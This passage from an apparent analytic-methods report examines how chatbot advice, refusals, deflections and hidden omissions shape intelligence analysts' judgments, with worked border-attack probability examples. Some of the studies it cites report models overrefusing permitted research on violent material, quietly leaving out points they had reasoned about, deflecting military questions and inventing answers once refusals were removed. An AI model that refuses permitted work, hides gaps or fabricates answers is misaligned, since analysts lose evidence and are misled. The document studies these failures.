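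The table shows the size of each bias in percentage points.

| Measure of bias | No chatbot | Optional | Compulsory | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra people who kept the hotel after paying more | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Extra people who chose the less reliable route after a missed flight | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Drop in people choosing the cheap subscription when a decoy was present | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

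The compulsory chatbot roughly halved the first bias and reduced the second by two-thirds, but it tripled the effect of the decoy. In BIT's own trials, the chatbot sometimes correctly warned that the decoy pushes people toward the expensive subscription, then recommended that subscription as the most logical choice. The reflective chatbot had no statistically significant effect on any of the three biases.

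In a fourth test, people estimated how many babies are born each day in the United States (about 9,900) after seeing a random number, either 100 or 50,000. Without a chatbot, the higher number raised the typical answer by about 24,000. With the compulsory chatbot, the increase was only about 2,000, which may just be because the chatbot could give roughly the right number.

BIT concludes that AI can reduce biases, depending on its design and on the bias. The results also fit a less reassuring explanation, that many people did what the chatbot advised. Their choices improved when its advice was good and got worse when it was bad. Two later questions, asked after BIT took the chatbot away, support this explanation, because people who had used it were no less prone to the sunk cost fallacy or the decoy effect than anyone else.

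The percentages are also uncertain because many people in the chatbot groups dropped out. In the group without a chatbot, 94 percent finished, compared with 70 percent with the compulsory chatbot and 65 percent with the reflective one. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more willing to take advice. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

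The typical participant took about 6 minutes without a chatbot and nearly 10 when required to use one, partly because the chatbot's replies took up to 10 seconds to appear.

### Measures against over-reliance

BIT tested whether a chatbot corrects people's mistakes. There is less evidence on how people can catch a chatbot's mistakes, which an agency also needs to know.

Writing down their own answer before seeing the model's may make analysts less likely to follow wrong advice, but it is not enough by itself. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment, all participants answered first, and they still changed their answer more than half the time when the robot's answer differed from theirs.

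Links to sources let an analyst check a claim, but only if the analyst opens them and reads carefully. The deepCOM tool cited sources even for its wrong answers, and the links in the *PaperTrail* experiment did not significantly reduce people's reliance on the model.

An analyst could also ask the model for the best case against its own answer. This resembles the 1984 exercise, but the model may do the thinking instead of the analyst. A model can usually write a persuasive argument for either side, so a persuasive counterargument is not evidence that the first answer was wrong. The arguments are more useful if they point to a fact the analyst can check. The closest thing to a test of this approach is BIT's reflective chatbot, which did little to reduce bias. However, that chatbot asked people questions about their own thinking rather than arguing against advice.

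Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose their errors are equally large and any two models' errors have a correlation of r. Averaging n models then reduces the variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, to this fraction of the original:

r + (1 − r) / n

Averaging the answers of three models whose errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) cuts the variance to a third. If r is 0.6, the variance falls only to 73 percent, and adding more models can't bring it below 60 percent. Models trained on similar text may well share many errors. For example, all six Chinese models failed the Taiwan test, so an analyst who compared their answers might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

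The West Point study can't show that lessons about AI made the cadets more careful. The ACH trial also gives reason for caution about training, because most of the analysts didn't follow the method even right after their course, with written instructions in front of them. The training game had more encouraging results, though it targeted people's own biases. A similar game could show analysts a model's answers, some of them wrong, and tell them immediately which errors they had missed.

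### Which old methods help with a model's errors

The older methods were designed to reduce mistakes in an analyst's reasoning, but a language model can introduce mistakes earlier, by changing or leaving out the evidence the analyst reasons from.

Suppose a model summarises the reports for the border matrix and omits the one about fresh blood. Without that row, the exercise has no negative scores, while the attack and the bluff still have −1 each. ACH now favours the exercise, which previously came last. The analyst has followed every step correctly, so the wrong conclusion looks carefully reasoned.

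Devil's advocacy can work better here, but only if the critic reads the original reports. A critic who reads only the same summary as the analyst will miss the same information. Source ratings help if the analyst can trace each claim to a rated report. Giving the model its own letter grade for reliability would be misleading because its performance varies so much from task to task.

The table compares the methods by how they work, since none of the trials tested them against both kinds of error.

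| Method | Can it catch a false claim? | Can it catch an omission? | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACH | Only if the analyst checks the evidence before scoring it | No, unless the analyst searches for missing evidence | Half a day's training, then 48 scores for a problem the size of the four-tribe task |
| Devil's advocacy | Yes, if the critic reads the originals | Yes, if the critic reads beyond the summary | A colleague's time on each judgment |
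| Source ratings | Only if the claim is traceable to a rated report | No | A short judgment on every report |
| Averaging analysts | Yes, if they didn't all rely on the same model | Yes, on the same condition | Two or three analysts instead of one |
| Answering first | Sometimes | Only if the analyst has read the originals | One extra judgment |
| Links to sources | Yes, if the analyst reads them | No | Reading each linked passage |
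| Counter-arguments from the model | Sometimes | Rarely, if the model works from the same summary | One more reply to read and check |
| Several models | Yes, if their errors differ | Yes, if they select different reports | More replies to compare |

The main complaint about the older structured techniques is the time they take. Almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said many analysts find them too slow, especially for work with short deadlines. Supporters answer that using a technique early saves time later in editing and in getting colleagues to agree, but Artner and colleagues give no measurements that would settle this. If a model saves an analyst three hours of reading, the agency could use one of them for checks and still save two, but only if managers don't shorten the deadline by all three.

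Omissions are the hardest errors to check for with little effort. If a model reads 200 reports and uses 20 in its summary, an analyst could read 15 of the other 180 at random. If 18 of those 180 contain something important, the analyst has about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one and learning that the summary is unreliable. If the model missed only one crucial report, such as one about blood supplies, the chance of finding it is about 8 percent. A keyword search for facts that would change the judgment would probably be a better use of the time, because the analyst can choose the keywords without seeing the model's summary.

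## How a missing answer can become a wrong judgment

When a model leaves a question unanswered and the analyst doesn't notice, the analyst may reach a wrong conclusion without reading a false statement. No published study appears to measure how refusals change analysts' conclusions, so this link is an inference from probability theory and research into other tasks.

### Exercise or attack: a worked example

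Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that the army at the border is equally likely to be holding an exercise or preparing to attack. She then learns four facts:

- The army has stored enough ammunition near the border for a week-long offensive. This is three times as likely if it is preparing to attack.
- Its drones have been surveying the bridges an attacker would need first. This is also three times as likely if it is preparing to attack.
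- It told its neighbour about an exercise in advance. This is twice as likely if it is holding an exercise.
- It hasn't called up its reservists. This is also twice as likely if it is holding an exercise.

If the facts are independent of one another under each explanation, she can multiply these ratios:

odds of attack = 1 × 3 × 3 × ½ × ½ = 2.25 to 1

That is a probability of 69 percent, which ODNI's scale calls "likely".

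But the analyst can only interpret the ammunition and the drone flights if she knows how much ammunition an offensive uses and which bridges matter. She asks a model, and it deflects by replying that armies store ammunition and fly drones for many reasons. If she concludes that neither fact is evidence for or against an offensive, she in effect replaces each 3 with a 1. The odds fall to 1 to 4, or 20 percent, on the border between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". If she later restores the 3 for just one of the two facts, she gets 43 percent, which is still "unlikely". ACH would not correct this error, because a fact that she scores as neutral for every explanation has no effect on the result.

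The example depends on the two facts being independent. If the drone flights added no information beyond the ammunition, the correct answer would be 43 percent, and she would still reach it with either fact missing. Losing both would still leave her at 20 percent.

### Visible and hidden gaps

An open refusal makes it clear to the analyst that her question is still unanswered, even though it gives her no more information about ammunition than a deflection does. She can ask a logistics specialist, search the files or try another model. If she finds nothing, she can tell the reader what is missing and lower her confidence. A deflection is more likely to produce an omission error because it gives her a paragraph about ammunition and no obvious reason to keep looking.

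Some evidence suggests that people keep looking when they can see that an answer is missing. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes a policy research assistant that tells users when it lacks evidence. One user rephrased questions until they worked, and another threatened to switch to Google if the assistant kept saying "I don't know". But this assistant abstained because it lacked evidence, and people may react differently to a refusal on safety grounds.

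Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied refusals in real chat logs by comparing cases in which the same model refused one prompt and answered a nearly identical one. In 7 of the 13 sets of logs with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect, and in one of them some users seem to have retried the refused request. The logs can't show whether users who left looked elsewhere or gave up, so an agency can't assume that analysts will always look elsewhere after a refusal. Models sometimes answer a prompt they have just refused, so asking again may be worth the few seconds it takes.

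A visible non-answer can also change what people believe. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans check political headlines with a chatbot. When the chatbot called a false headline "unverifiable", trust in the headline fell by about half a point on a five-point scale. For true headlines, trust fell by 0.63 points in one experiment and rose by 0.19 in the other. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT earlier, in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. Belief in false headlines rose by 9 percentage points when the model was unsure, but this result comes from only two headlines. The effects went in different directions, but they show that people don't always treat a non-answer as neutral. An analyst should treat a safety refusal as neutral, since it is no evidence of what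 the army intends.

Hidden gaps in answers may be more common than refusal counts suggest. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics. Only 12 produced an error or a blank reply, but the answers often left out important points that appeared in the model's written reasoning. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that models tended to either refuse openly or leave things out, rarely both. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are complete. FitzGerald and colleagues found deflection rates of up to 21 percent on military questions.

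Measurements of how people respond when a machine misses something are rare, but *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* found that readers went along with the AI in 70 percent of the cases in which it missed a finding. Some of them would have missed those findings anyway, since readers did much worse overall without the AI. But they could check the scan themselves, unlike an analyst who reads only a summary.

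Users' preferences may encourage developers to build models whose replies obscure what is missing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people preferred a partial, general reply to a refusal, even when the reply contained nothing they could act on. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues asked 599 people to rate a chatbot's replies. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate than correct ones. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5. A short explanation raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no clear difference when they were frequent. An agency that chose between models based on analysts' satisfaction could easily end up with the one that deflects or guesses.

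### Why gaps on violent topics do more harm

Suppose the analyst had lost two of her four facts at random. There are six possible pairs:

| Facts lost | Number of pairs | Resulting probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both that point to an attack | 1 | 20% |
| One of each kind | 4 | 60% |
| Both that point to an exercise | 1 | 90% |

The average is 58 percent. Random gaps make her judgment less reliable, but the errors go in both directions, so colleagues with different gaps could partly correct one another. A model that always deflects on violent topics would lead every analyst who relied on it to 20 percent.

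Such gaps can also make an attack look more likely than it should. If the ammunition would last only a day and the model deflects the question, the analyst misses good evidence for an exercise. In both cases, the analyst loses some of the evidence that best distinguishes an attack from an exercise.

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) measured how non-random gaps can distort a statistical estimate. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. It labelled half of them, refused in 21 percent of cases, and answered "Unknown" for most of the other unlabelled voters. The "Unknown" answers fell disproportionately on older Black voters, which made Black voters as a group look younger than they were. Estimates based on Haiku's labels overstated the age gap between White and Black voters, which was actually 4.3 years, by 6.0 years.

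Wrong labels caused part of that error. The part caused by missing labels disappeared when the researchers filled the gaps with a tool that labels every name. If the gaps had been unrelated to age, they would only have made the sample smaller. This is the closest published case of missing answers changing a conclusion, although many of the gaps may have been abstentions and no analyst's judgment was involved.

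There is also evidence that violent content causes gaps in practice. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small Llama models to find themes in interviews with 21 survivors of gun violence. Although the prompts explained that the work was research, the models refused 44 percent of requests on average, most often because of the violence described. Refusals removed up to 65 percent of a survivor's account.

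However, Zhu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of requests refused and how well the models' themes matched those found by human researchers. This is probably because the main themes came up many times, so the models could find them in the passages they did process. Repetition might similarly protect an analyst when dozens of reports describe the same troop movement, but not when only one report mentions fresh blood supplies.

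Johns and colleagues also argue that refusals on military law tend to concentrate on high-consequence questions, but their test produced too few refusals to show this.

### More answers, more wrong answers

A model that refuses less leaves fewer gaps, but it also gives analysts more wrong answers to accept. A simple formula estimates how many they adopt:

errors adopted = answers given × share wrong × share of wrong answers followed

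The table applies it to two invented models that each receive the same 100 questions.

| | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 60 | 90 |
| Share wrong | 10% | 20% |
| Share of wrong answers followed | 50% | 50% |
| **Errors adopted** | **3** | **9** |
| Questions unanswered | 40 | 10 |

These figures hold if the models do equally well on the 60 questions both answer, and if the permissive model gets 12 of its 30 extra answers wrong because those questions are harder. The permissive model also gives 18 more correct answers. The 50 percent rate is an illustration, since measured rates range from about 8 percent for West Point cadets identifying aircraft to 80 percent for people who consulted a chatbot on logic puzzles.

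The unanswered questions also have a cost. Let g be the share of them that the analyst never answers from another source. If an unfilled gap is as bad as an adopted error, and the other sources are always right, the totals are:

cautious model: 3 + 40g

permissive model: 9 + 10g

The two models cause the same number of problems when analysts leave a fifth of the gaps unfilled (g = 0.2). If refusals are open and analysts fill nine gaps in ten, the cautious model causes 7 problems and the permissive one 10. If the models deflect and half of the gaps go unfilled, the cautious model causes 23 and the permissive one 14. The case for a cautious model therefore depends heavily on whether its users can see what it hasn't answered. In real work, some problems would be more serious than others, since missing one sign of an attack could matter more than copying ten wrong tank counts.

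The assumption that extra answers are less accurate has some support. Pipal and colleagues tried four wordings of their instruction, and every wording that reduced refusals also made the models' labels less accurate. One would expect this when a model refuses because a question is hard, but a safety refusal may block an easy question. If only 10 percent of the permissive model's extra answers were wrong, analysts would adopt 4.5 errors instead of 9.

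Analysts may not follow both models' wrong answers equally often. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people an AI adviser for financial decisions. For some, the adviser said it would advise selectively, then withheld advice on two decisions. On later decisions, people who considered themselves financially expert accepted 53 percent of its advice, compared with 38 percent when the adviser had always given some. Everyone else accepted 68 percent from the selective adviser and 73 percent from the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

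All of the advice in that experiment was sound, so greater acceptance was harmless. Analysts probably consider themselves experts too, and a model that openly declines some questions might make them more willing to accept its other answers, including wrong ones. Nahar and colleagues found no sign that refusals made a chatbot's other answers seem more accurate, but they only asked people to rate the answers and did not measure whether people followed them.

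Having an answer available can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions about visual details in films. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions without AI and 6 percent when they could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

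Paying people for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones helped only a little. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, people declined to answer 1 percent of the questions without these incentives and 7 percent with them. People who had the incentives but no AI declined to answer 39 percent. An analyst's model would be right far more often, so these figures overstate the likely harm. But they suggest that a permissive model could lead an analyst to write a confident error in a draft instead of "we don't know."

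### Keeping abstention when refusals are cut

Removing safety refusals doesn't give a model any new knowledge, so it still needs to say when it can't answer. Many of the questions in FitzGerald and colleagues' machine-written test set are unanswerable or contain invented terms. Their EdgeRunner 20B model originally refused 95 percent of the questions and answered 4 percent. After the researchers removed its refusals, it answered 76 percent and abstained on almost none, so it probably made up many of its answers.

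The original model had abstained on only 0.1 percent of the questions, so it rarely admitted ignorance even before it was altered. Its refusals had been preventing made-up answers by accident. Other models refuse less often and still abstain on some questions. Command R+, for example, answered 57 percent of the same questions and abstained on nearly 10 percent.

Instructions can also help. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models built for step-by-step reasoning still handled unanswerable questions badly. But a system prompt describing when to say "I don't know" made models abstain more often without answering far fewer of the questions they should answer. In the invented example, if the permissive model abstained on 6 of the 18 questions it got wrong, analysts would adopt 6 errors instead of 9, lose no correct answers, and see the new gaps.

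An agency buying a model that refuses less should include unanswerable questions in its tests, such as who commands a brigade that doesn't exist. A test that measured only refusals would reward the model for inventing a name.

### What analysts and managers could record

An agency could replace the invented numbers with its own by keeping a short record of each gap. In the border example, it might look like this:

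| Unanswered question | Reason | Substitute source | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long would this ammunition last in an offensive? | Deflection | Logistics specialist | 20% → 43% |
| Which bridges would an attacker need first? | Refusal | Military engineer | 43% → 69% |
| Which brigade uses this vehicle marking? | Abstention | None found | No change |

The best response to a gap depends on its cause. If a runtime filter blocked the answer, the system's operator can adjust the filter. If the model refused, rewording the request or trying another model may produce an answer. If the model abstained, the agency may need to collect more information. A manager can estimate g from the share of gaps that have no substitute source.

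The last column shows how much the gaps matter. If filling gaps on violent topics repeatedly raises analysts' estimates of the chance of an attack, the model is probably biasing their judgments toward "exercise". If the estimates move in both directions, the harm is probably less systematic. These figures would still be rough, because analysts will search hardest for the answers they expect to matter.

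Analysts can't record a gap they haven't noticed. One way to find gaps is to write down the questions before opening the model, then check whether each one received a specific answer. Asking a second model to look for gaps is a poor substitute. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI judges on clinical notes. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 (0.5 is chance) at telling notes with added or altered content from clean versions, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the flaw was an omission.

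Managers also need to check a sample of the questions the model answered and count the wrong answers that reached analysts' drafts. A record of gaps alone would make the permissive model look better than it is, because it would include the gap left by every refusal but none of the errors analysts adopted.
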